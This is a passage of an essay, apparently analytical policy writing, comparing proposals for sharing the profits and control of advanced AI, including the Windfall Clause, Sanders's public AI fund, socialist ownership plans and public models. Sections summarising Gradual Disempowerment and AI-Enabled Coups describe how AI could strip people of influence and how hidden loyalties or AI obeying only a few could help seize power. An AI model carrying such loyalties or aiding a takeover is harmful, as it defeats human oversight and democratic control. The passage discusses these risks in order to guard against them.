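O'Keefe and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They grant that someone might reasonably want all humans to have a say in how a firm uses an AI powerful enough to earn a windfall. They are sympathetic and leave open the possibility that everyone should share control, but reply that their report is about who should benefit from advanced AI. They say the question of who should control it is more complex and needs separate work.

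They are firmer about the money and want a legitimate and accountable process for deciding who gets it. Citizens might therefore elect the people who spend the windfall but have no vote on who decides what the AI does to earn it.

Making the distributor's shares non-voting avoids the legal problems of transferring large stakes in a company. But O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that an ownership stake might help the distributor hold a powerful firm to its promise. Non-voting shares would help only a little with this, because the distributor could sue the directors for breaching the duties they owe shareholders but could not replace them.

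The two families of proposal differ most clearly over control. Socialists disagree about whether a state, a union or a cooperative should own the machines, but most of them want the public to control what it owns. The founders' company would fully meet the standards of the Windfall Clause, which requires a company to share its profits but not control.

Socialist and longtermist proposals differ more on control than the people on each side do. The left-leaning economist Dean Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, wants companies to pay their income tax in non-voting shares, so a 25% tax rate would mean handing over 25% of the shares. He would give the public an income but deliberately withhold control from the government. Meanwhile, AI safety researchers have written some of the most worried work about who will control AI.

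Sharing the income may make it harder to change who has control. O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether signing the clause could give a firm political cover for bad behaviour, and answer that many worthwhile policies carry this risk and that outsiders should keep pressuring firms. But a politician who wanted to regulate the founders' company would have to explain to every voter why their payment might be smaller the next year.

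### Furendal's arguments from democracy

One of Furendal's two democratic reasons for collective ownership is that people should have a say in decisions that shape their lives. Voters already influence AI companies through laws and publicly funded research, but this mostly lets them react to decisions that other people have made. Executives have no mandate from the public, even if they want exactly what the public wants. Furendal draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that whatever justifies democracy in a state also justifies it in a business.

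Dahl's argument, taken literally, would put the bakery under democratic control too. It is more convincing for AI companies because their decisions affect people who were never their customers. But people can have a right to a say in a company without owning it. Furendal suggests, among other things, giving civil society groups seats on company boards. He also notes that nationalising Silicon Valley might empower Americans but would leave most of the world without influence.

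Critics say that public control would slow progress. Furendal replies that people should decide the right pace democratically, and that some might think it wasteful for rival companies to build several nearly identical models. This is a fair reply within one country, but a country that slowed down alone would control only its own companies' pace.

Furendal's other argument is that owners of very profitable companies can undermine democracy. They can lobby against laws they dislike, but they can also influence policy without lobbying, because a government that wants jobs and investment may drop a tax before any company threatens to leave. Redistribution and regulation depend on governments, so a powerful enough company can weaken them too.

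This counts heavily against sharing income alone. A firm that earns 2% of gross world product, or $2.2 trillion a year, would pay about $230 billion under the Windfall Clause and keep almost $2 trillion. The American elections of 2024, for president and Congress together, cost about $16 billion, so one year of the firm's remaining profits would pay for more than 120 such elections. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that the clause only "mildly" reduces the danger that a firm with a windfall will corrupt the courts and lawmakers.

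Taking more of the money would help, but founders would still have the power to decide where to build data centres and whom to refuse as a customer. Furendal therefore thinks that elected representatives need to take part in these decisions within companies. This requires the public's shares to carry votes. A fund that held half of a company in non-voting stock would have no more say over its lobbying than a charity that received half of its profits.

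There are other ways to limit corporate power, such as breaking up companies or restricting political donations. Furendal would answer that powerful companies can block these too. That may be true, but such companies would presumably fight a government takeover even harder.

### The same worry from AI safety

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the study of catastrophic risk. Most earlier writing on that subject concerned AI systems that seize power suddenly. The paper argues that people could lose control of society gradually, without any single dramatic advance or hostile AI.

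They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ruins its workers loses revenue, and an army may refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over this work, people have less to withhold. They can still vote, but the government no longer needs the officials, soldiers and taxpayers who once made it risky to ignore an election.

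Political scientists have made a similar argument about oil. A government funded mainly by oil needs little from its citizens and may feel free to ignore them. Norway is the usual counterexample, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. A country that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have to rely on its own institutions being as strong.

A dividend keeps people important as customers, because they have money to spend, but does not make anyone need their work. Even as customers, they would matter only in proportion to their share of income. If the public received 5% of all income, companies would have much more reason to please whoever received the other 95%.

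Furendal fears what the owners will do with their power, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the owners may lose it too. Companies that let AI make their decisions would be faster and cheaper than companies that waited for human approval, and competition would push the rest to follow. An elected council in charge of a company would face the same pressure. If the company made a million decisions a day, the councillors would have to rely on AI to make most of them and to summarise the results. Public ownership of a single company would therefore be a weak remedy. A public owner with enough votes in every large AI company might do better, because it could slow them all down together, at least within one country.

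*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People who are losing influence may notice and resist. *It's Time to Topple the AI Oligarchy* (Kampf-Lassin, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which more than 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. In July New York's governor signed a one-year pause on building them, the first by any American state, and Denver passed its own. Campaigners for these pauses used the control they already had as residents and voters, without owning any AI company. However, companies can build elsewhere, so a local pause may affect where AI grows more than how fast.

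### What socialists want to control

In the summer of 2026, Sanders's plan started an argument among American socialists about whether public ownership would give the public control. Guastella and Burgis supported nationalisation. According to Jacobin, Burgis wrote in *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* that the case for taking more than half of the companies was stronger than most people realised.

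WSWS (2026), a Trotskyist news site, attacked the plan before Sanders had published his bill. It predicted that the same executives would go on running the companies for profit, with the state as a "junior partner", while workers would own and decide nothing. The bill gives the fund more power than this suggests, with half of the votes, but the fund's commissioners would cast those votes, and employees would not elect the commissioners.

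A government can also own shares in a company without controlling it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, say the central question is whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public life. They complain that public debate played almost no part in the Trump administration's share deals. The government's stake in Intel had risen to five times its original value by July 2026, but the public got almost no influence over the company because the government had agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters.

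Cecilia Rikap goes further and argues that the largest technology companies control businesses they don't own. In *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (Green European Journal, 2026), she says they do this through the cloud, the computing power and software that companies rent over the internet. Even Netflix rents much of the software behind its service. Customers can use such software while connected but never see the code, so they can't take it elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the main clouds and can observe and organise much of what happens on them. They also fund start-ups and carry out about 90% of their research jointly with other organisations, which lets them influence what universities study.

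These three companies have around 65% of the world market for public cloud services, according to Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026). Most of the companies and governments that tried to do without them gave up because of the cost or the risk of falling behind. If a state took over an AI developer that rented its computing power, the developer would still depend on its cloud provider.

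Rikap's argument is a good reason to extend public ownership beyond companies like OpenAI. It is a weaker objection to Sanders's bill, which also covers AI data centres and would give the fund half of the votes in the businesses that run them. The bill doesn't address her other complaint, that people outside the United States would have no vote.

*Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, published by Jacobin, argues that even elected officials should not govern AI. People's control over the technology should depend on how deeply it affects them. Workers whose jobs AI threatens may have the largest stake.

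This principle is hard to turn into a voting rule. Suppose a hospital network wants AI to read its scans. Two hundred radiologists would lose their jobs, and a million patients would get their results a day sooner. With one vote each, the patients could outvote the radiologists by 5,000 to one. If losing a job counted 10,000 times as much as waiting a day, the radiologists would win by two to one. Someone has to choose this weight, and their choice largely determines the outcome.

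*Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*, also in Jacobin, suggests purpose trusts instead. A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim rather than for particular people, and its trustees must use their powers to pursue it. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia gave all of its voting shares to such a trust and the non-voting shares, worth far more, to an environmental organisation. If several trusts with different aims owned AI companies, one might work on medicine and another on education, and no government would control them all.

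This idea is closer to the longtermist side than its socialist setting suggests, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. A trust can free a company from its investors' control without making it accountable to the public. Even excellent trustees are in much the same position as the founders in the thought experiment unless people outside the trust can choose or dismiss them.

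### Whether a new owner would change the technology

Some socialists reject the question of who should own AI. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI*, in Jacobin, calls for a socialist movement against AI, arguing that a public owner would take over a technology designed to cheapen labour.

The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* offers some historical support. It cites the historian David Noble, who found that when there was more than one way to automate a factory, owners chose methods that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even when this made production somewhat less efficient. But this evidence also gives socialists a reason to take over the companies, because different owners could choose different designs. A public owner might build a model that helps nurses make more decisions themselves, where a private one would build a model that lets a hospital hire fewer nurses.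 A public owner could still cut jobs, though, especially if it needed the money.

The Ideas Letter essay mainly criticizes Aaron Benanav, whose plan for a democratic economy is one of the most detailed recent ones. Under his plan, people would receive credits they could spend but not trade. Firms would use a separate currency, called points, which they could spend only on production and investment. Democratic investment boards would give points to projects after weighing several aims, such as free time, care and the environment. Firms would still compete, but they could not keep profits or use them to decide what the economy should build next.

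The essay objects that AI changes the values such boards would use to judge it. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of everyday life, yet using them is already changing what people expect from teachers, writers and friends. A board deciding how much schoolchildren should rely on AI would consist of people whose opinions AI had helped to form, a problem that better voting procedures wouldn't solve.

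The same is true of books and television, and people still make decisions about both. But the essay's practical suggestion doesn't depend on the strongest version of its argument. The suggestion is that many cities, cooperatives and movements should run their own AI projects and drop the ones they dislike. A city might train an open model on public documents and use it in schools and clinics under rules that residents set. Archivists could build models for endangered languages.

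Projects like these would give people an alternative, which customers of the founders' company lack. They would not give people control over the most powerful models, and many would have to rent computing power, probably from one of Rikap's three companies.

### The danger of a powerful state

Baker opposes Sanders's fund mainly because of who might control it. He accuses President Trump of using the government to enrich his family and to make private companies suppress criticism. Voters have elected Trump twice, and Baker asks why progressives would want to give such a president more power over AI.

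Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project replies that Trump doesn't need shares to pressure companies. The government owned no part of the television network CBS, Baker's own example, or of Anthropic when it forced the company to take its Fable model offline. Trump has done much less with companies the government owns. In his first term he stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, from outsourcing some computing jobs. More recently he used a special government share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open.

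Bruenig is right that private ownership gives companies little protection from a determined president. But the Tennessee Valley Authority is poor evidence about AI, because a president can use a power station for little besides generating electricity. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites wider evidence from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that politicians often interfere in state-owned companies for political reasons. The institute, which favours free markets, expects state-controlled AI firms to focus on pleasing politicians.

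Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much worse danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the help of many other people, who can refuse. AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and spies instead. The report identifies three ways this could help a small group take power. Leaders might openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

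Company executives pose this danger as well as heads of state, so private ownership of AI does not remove it. Full nationalisation could make it worse, because the people who command the army would also command the companies that build its AI. Sanders's proposed 50% stake for the fund is safer than 100% in this respect, since neither the fund nor the private shareholders could outvote the other. But shareholders don't give a model its daily instructions, and the report's main safeguards would work under any owner. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with coups, independent experts should check them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions should have access to the most powerful capabilities.

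Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, says that no major power has combined democratic accountability, public control of AI infrastructure and competitive technology. China, where private companies cannot resist the government, gives up accountability. The United States relies on a few private firms that answer to their shareholders, and Europe has ambitious rules but depends on technology that others own. These few cases do not prove the combination impossible, but a government that wants it has no working example to copy.

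### The danger of a lenient owner

A government that owns AI companies might also regulate them too weakly. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a public fund would want NVIDIA to sell as many chips as possible, like any other investor. They say on the blog Schneier on Security that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change. A writer in Prospect, discussing OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake, similarly argues that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong reason to want the companies to succeed.

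This could happen with Sanders's fund. Suppose a new safety rule would reduce the companies' value by 10%. The fund would lose $700 billion, and at a 5% payout each American's yearly payment would fall by about $103. If the rule also reduced each person's risk of dying that year by one in 100,000, American officials would value that reduction at about $130 per person. The rule would be worth having, but a manager who looked only at the fund's returns would oppose it.

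Bruenig thinks critics of state ownership contradict one another, since some expect the state to interfere too much and others expect it to regulate too little. He says that how a state behaves as an owner depends on what its officials want. He adds that ownership gives the state quick, detailed control, which suits a technology that changes faster than lawmakers can write rules.

Both fears could come true at once, though. A government could ignore a dangerous product because it brought in money and also use the company against its opponents. Bruenig is right that officials' aims matter, but a large public stake also affects those aims, especially once voters rely on the payments.

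Taxes create some of the same temptation. The American government already takes 21% of corporate profits, so it gains when AI companies do well. Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer a tax on data centres' energy use or on tokens, and either would raise more money as companies used more AI. A 50% stake creates a stronger temptation because a fall in share prices would immediately reduce the fund's value.

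The special share in U.S. Steel suggests a way to avoid this conflict. It gives the government vetoes but no dividends, the reverse of the non-voting shares that Baker and O'Keefe and colleagues propose. A similar share in an AI company could let a regulator block a dangerous release without losing any income. But it would not reassure Baker, because a president could abuse that veto too.

### Publicly built models

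Schneier and Nathan Sanders would handle income and control separately. Governments would raise the money through taxes and influence AI by building their own models, which public institutions would run under democratic control. Private companies could stay in business but would have to offer something at least as good as the public models. Schneier and Sanders compare this "AI Public Option" to a public health insurance plan that competes with private insurers.

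Schneier and Nathan Sanders give the example of Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Its builders used suitably licensed data and public computers that run on renewable energy. Schneier and Sanders concede that it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they value it for being more open about how it works and for respecting copyright and European rules.

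A public model would address part of the complaint about the founders' company, because people who distrusted the founders could use something else. A school might accept a slightly weaker model if parents could find out how it worked and what happened to their children's data. Whether private companies would then behave better depends on how many customers would switch. A bank that loses money whenever its software misses a fraud will probably buy the best model available, whoever owns it.

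A public alternative also wouldn't stop a private company from releasing something dangerous. Schneier and Nathan Sanders present the public alternative as an addition to regulation, so the government would still have to stand up to the companies that Furendal fears.

Governments could try to build models as good as the private ones. Furendal thinks an international project on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory, could compete for money and talent, since many engineers also care about discovery and prestige. But a public project would need far more money than CERN's yearly budget of a little over $1 billion, since Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from a single round of share sales. If the project succeeded, its model would be powerful enough for Baker's objection to apply to it too.

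## Who brings the change about, and when

Advocates of a public share in AI differ on who should create it, though each has a reason to act soon. O'Keefe and colleagues would ask companies to promise it before they become rich. Sanders would have Congress take it by law, and some socialists would first replace the government, including Congress.

### Promising before anyone has won

Imagine 20 AI companies, each with a 1% chance of one day owing $200 billion, in today's money, under a profit-sharing contract. The expected cost to each company is

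*0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion*

Suppose that signing is worth $3 billion to a company, because researchers prefer to work there and customers think better of it. The company then comes out $1 billion ahead. In general, signing pays as long as

*p × D < B*

where *p* is the chance of owing the money, *D* is the amount, and *B* is the benefit of having signed. With these invented figures, a company should sign only while its chance of having to pay is below 1.5%.

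| Company | Chance of owing $200 billion | Expected cost | Worth signing for $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 20 at the start | 1% | $2 billion | Yes |
| The leader, a few years later | 50% | $100 billion | No |
| A company that has fallen far behind | 0.01% | $20 million | Yes, but it will almost certainly never pay |

By the time the leader has a strong motive to refuse, it can also afford the lobbyists and lawyers to resist pressure. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues warn that "the clock is ticking". They would also prefer that people negotiate while the economy is calm, before a few become much richer and everyone else resents it.

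If the leading firm signed early, it would have to break a contract to avoid sharing its gains, rather than just decline to share them. That helps only if courts can still enforce the contract, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law might not constrain a firm this powerful.

The promise costs each company little because the company will probably never have to pay, but that also makes the promise worth little to the public. If all 20 companies sign and only one can win, there is a 20% chance that one of them pays, so the public can expect $40 billion, the same amount the companies together expect to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the public would benefit in some ways even without a payment, such as by feeling less anxious about AI. They add that companies discount distant costs heavily, while a lasting concentration of power is bad whenever it begins.

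They also point out that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall. NVIDIA's profits are growing so fast that signing would probably no longer be cheap.

### A contract or a tax

The argument for acting early also applies to taxes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose idea Sanders put into his bill, tell the left that it has a window of opportunity and should consider the consequences of missing it.

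In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a contract partly because they thought a tax that funded worldwide payments was politically unrealistic. They also worried that if lawmakers can't tax a windfall before it exists, they will find it much harder once a company can spend that windfall on lobbying against them. Companies might also prefer a donation because, unlike paying a tax, it earns them credit for generosity.

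*The Windfall Clause* does not propose the clause as a replacement for taxation. It grants that a democratic government's tax is often more legitimate and that companies might comply with it more reliably. It suggests letting a well-designed global tax take the clause's place, with an independent body to judge whether a particular tax was good enough.

Their point about feasibility looks weaker now. No AI company has announced signing a Windfall Clause, while a much heavier tax has at least become a Senate bill. Neither has raised any money. Voluntary sharing has gone further in other forms, though, including the pledges by Anthropic's founders.

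Their worry about lobbying looks stronger. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders complained that it is hard to talk with AI executives whose companies can spend money against their opponents in elections.

Furendal expects the clause to remain "an empty promise" because AI companies, OpenAI in particular, have retreated from their early ideals. He wrote this in 2024, a year before OpenAI dropped its profit cap. He finds changes in taxation more promising, but notes that capital can move, so countries compete to offer low taxes and may be unable to set the rate their citizens want. A contract would still bind a company that moved abroad, but somebody would first have to persuade the company to sign it.

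### Sharing as protection

Companies might sign to protect themselves from expropriation or heavy taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that people who stood to receive the money would press their government to leave the firm alone, and that other countries would object if the firm's home country nationalised profits promised to the world. They also hope regular payments would remove one cause of popular pressure for "drastic responses".

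Many socialists want a drastic response, so to them benefit-sharing looks like a way to buy off that demand. The owners would give up part of the income to keep the companies, and people who depended on the payments would have a reason to defend the owners.

A defender can call the same deal a bargain that leaves everyone better off. Suppose a company will earn $1 trillion, and there is a 30% chance that the government will take it over. If the owners promise the public 20% of the money, the chance of a takeover falls to 5%.

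| What each side can expect | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $700 billion | $760 billion |
| Public, if a takeover wastes nothing | $300 billion | $240 billion |
| Public, if a takeover destroys half of the company's value | $150 billion | $215 billion |

The owners gain from the deal either way, but the public gains only if a takeover would destroy more than about a quarter of the company's value, for instance through lawsuits and staff leaving. O'Keefe and colleagues assume something like this when they say that a struggle over the windfall would consume resources and leave all sides worse off. A socialist should reject the deal if they think a takeover would go smoothly, or if they want control of the company, which the table leaves out.

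There is some historical evidence that people can accept such deals and still demand more. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance, partly to draw workers away from the socialists, whose organisations he had banned. Workers got the insurance, but in 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party.

The protection could also fail because the public doubts the company's motives. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 9% of Americans thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did it mainly to benefit themselves. Americans might be just as suspicious of a promise to share profits. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that signing could draw politicians' attention to a firm's expected earnings and make the firm a target for nationalisation.

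Giving the government shares might also protect companies from milder interference. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If new rules would cut a company's value by 10%, for example, its owners would lose less by giving away 5% of the stock to avoid them. This explanation fits OpenAI, which has reportedly discussed a 5% stake, better than Anthropic, which has not offered any stock.

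Fortune (2026) calls a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Whether the stake is a bailout depends on whether the government pays for it. If the shares were free, the government would lose nothing on them if the company failed, but owning them might tempt it to rescue the company with public money.

### How socialists expect to get there

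Socialists have traditionally relied on organised workers, who can stop production, and on parties that can win elections and change the law. The Meidner plan needed both, since unions designed it and only parliament could enact it. Revolutionary socialists think neither is enough while the existing state survives, because they believe it exists to protect owners.

Sanders is taking the parliamentary route by trying to win over other senators. If Congress passed his bill, the companies would keep operating under the same constitution.

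John Case, a former union organiser, wants something broader. He calls for an "anti-monopoly coalition" in a piece on the website of the Communist Party USA, which notes that his opinions are not necessarily the party's. The coalition would put the development of AI and its energy supply under international control, and the finance for both under public control. He thinks this requires a new government that answers to the working class. He doesn't say whether voters would elect that government or what it would do about countries that refused to join.

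The Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site (WSWS) rejects Sanders's route entirely. It calls him a "safety valve" who leads angry workers back to the Democratic Party. It wants workers to expropriate the large technology companies and run them as public utilities, with shorter hours, full pay and no job losses. To do this, workers would have to organise independently of both main parties, the union leadership and the rest of the American left, including Jacobin.

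Sanders wants to use the American state, Case wants to put a different government in charge of it, and the World Socialist Web Site wants workers to overthrow the system that the state defends. Case and the World Socialist Web Site would regard even a complete victory for Sanders as inadequate.

The World Socialist Web Site also predicted that the fund would serve as a framework for bailing out the companies. Sanders's bill, published a few days later, banned using the fund for bailouts, according to Roll Call. This answers only part of the objection, because Congress could still rescue the companies with other money, and it would have more reason to if the public owned half of them.

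The socialist routes also have a time limit, because automation weakens strikes. For now, staff at AI companies are an exception and keep their bargaining power. OpenAI's employees used theirs to bring back an executive in 2023, and they could use it for other goals. But AI company staff will also become easier to replace as AI does more of the companies' research.

### Seven in ten Americans

Public opinion is the best evidence that Sanders's route might work. On 18 and 19 June 2026, as he introduced his bill, the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults about a bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public".

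Verasight told 849 of them, chosen at random, only that "a Senator" had proposed this, and 69% were in favour. It told the other 841 that the senator was Sanders, and 64% were in favour. The 5-point gap could be chance, because the margin of error for the whole sample is 2.8 percentage points, which implies about 4 points for each half and more than 5 for the difference between them.

Sanders's name seems to matter more to Republicans. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59% of Republicans supported the proposal when it was attributed to an unnamed senator, and 48% did when it was attributed to Sanders. Among Democrats, 82% supported the unnamed version.

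The support may not be very firm. Only 21% of those who read the unnamed version supported it strongly, while 48% supported it "somewhat". The question had no "don't know" option. When Verasight offered one in a question about whether the government or Anthropic was the better judge of a model's safety, 56% chose it. The wording also left out the strongest objections, which are that shareholders would get no compensation and that people chosen by the president would vote the shares. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc 2026) includes the effect of the wording among the reasons for caution. Still, a majority would support the proposal even if a fuller description lowered support by 15 points.

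Congress is much less enthusiastic. By mid-August BillTrack50 (2026) still listed only one sponsor for the bill, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. Trump, who has negotiated for stakes in companies instead of taxing them, could veto a new version until January 2029.

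A later Democratic majority could try to use the Senate's budget procedure, which lets tax measures pass with a simple majority. But that procedure excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so the bill might lose its rules on board seats and on splitting up companies. Sanders's fund could then receive income but have less control.

Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports that even under a voluntary deal, the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, unless it used a separate body linked to the government. Patrick Schena of Tufts University, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, thinks an AI fund could be a start. But in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), he says that it would take consensus, discipline and strong governance, and that all three are scarce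 in Washington.

### Courts and borders

If the bill passed, shareholders would sue. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Ilya Somin argues that the bill would violate the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. O'Keefe and colleagues predicted in 2020 that a government that acquired shares in AI firms would face this legal challenge and intense political opposition.

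The government would reply that taxes are not takings, as the Supreme Court affirmed in 2013. Shareholders could cite a 2015 case in which the court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for making them hand over part of their crop. That programme was not a tax, but the ruling also weakens the precedent that Bearer-Friend and Polcz draw from Maryland's oyster shells, because the court said the oysters had belonged to the state, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers. Sanders's lawyers might therefore have to show that AI companies are built from something the public owns, which is the least secure step in the argument from common inheritance.

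If the government lost, it would have to pay for the shares. The Sanders office estimates that the shares are worth $7 trillion, which is more than the federal government collects in a year.

A second constitutional problem is the rule that Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population. Glogower (2024), in *Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, calls this the most important limit on Congress's power to tax today. Suppose two states have equal populations, but residents of one own $900 billion in AI stock and residents of the other own $100 billion. A direct tax meant to raise half of the total would have to collect $250 billion from each state, which is more than the second state's residents own in AI stock. Bloomberg Government's *Revival of the Wealth Tax May Prompt Constitutional Challenges* predicts that a federal wealth tax will fail for this reason. Sanders's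 bill therefore depends on the courts accepting that its tax is an excise.

Critics quoted by The Center Square, an American news service, expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. Established companies would find it hard to leave even without the bill's rules against it, because they can't easily move their data centres overseas.

Investors would also have to believe that the tax will happen only once. Congress cannot guarantee this, because a later Congress can change the law, and a fund that paid every voter $1,000 might make a second tax popular. A company that signs a Windfall Clause at least knows in advance what it will owe under the clause, though its government could still tax it.

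### What each route does to the race

AI developers are racing one another, and each may skip safety work to stay ahead. A plan for sharing the gains could slow this race or speed it up.

The effect of a Windfall Clause depends largely on which firms sign it. Bova and colleagues found that a race could become much safer if every competitor pledged a large part of the prize. If only some firms sign, investors may prefer those that don't, and O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause might not be worth pursuing if such perverse incentives proved unavoidable.

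A tax that takes half of every company would not by itself make companies more careful. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of winning a $1 trillion market if it releases its model now, and a 40% chance if it spends six months on testing first. If we ignore the risk of disaster, the expected value is $600 billion for releasing now and $400 billion for testing first. If the public takes half, these become $300 billion and $200 billion, so the owners still prefer to release now.

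By contrast, a public fund that owned half of this company and half of its only rival would get $500 billion whichever of them won. It would gain nothing from the rush and would share in any disaster, so it would have a reason to vote for testing at both companies. This is probably the best safety argument for Sanders's plan over a small stake without votes, but it applies only to companies that the fund partly owns. If the rival were Chinese, the fund would lose $100 billion on average from the delay and might have as much reason to rush as anyone.

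The Trump administration's approach could have this effect on a larger scale, since a government that owns shares in its country's AI companies has another reason to help them beat foreign competitors. Case similarly objects to nationalisation by any single state because he fears it would reinforce competition between nations.

The threat of expropriation could make the AI race worse before any expropriation took place. Owners who expected to lose their companies in five years would want to earn as much as possible before then, and would have little reason to pay for safety work that only helped later. The World Socialist Web Site does not explain how workers would handle the period before expropriation. Promising owners compensation would reduce the danger, but paying it would return much of what expropriation is supposed to take.

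Sanders has proposed separate legislation to make AI safe rather than relying on public ownership. In September he and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

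This bill would restrain every developer in the United States, whoever owned it, so none would fall behind an American rival by being careful. It would probably also reduce the value of AI companies, and therefore of the fund from which Sanders wants to pay every American $1,000 a year. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

Even if it passed, it would not bind developers in other countries. In April Sanders hosted a forum of American, Canadian and Chinese AI scientists. By Case's account, they agreed that superintelligence threatens human existence and differed mainly on how soon it might arrive. Their governments, however, have not agreed to stop its development.
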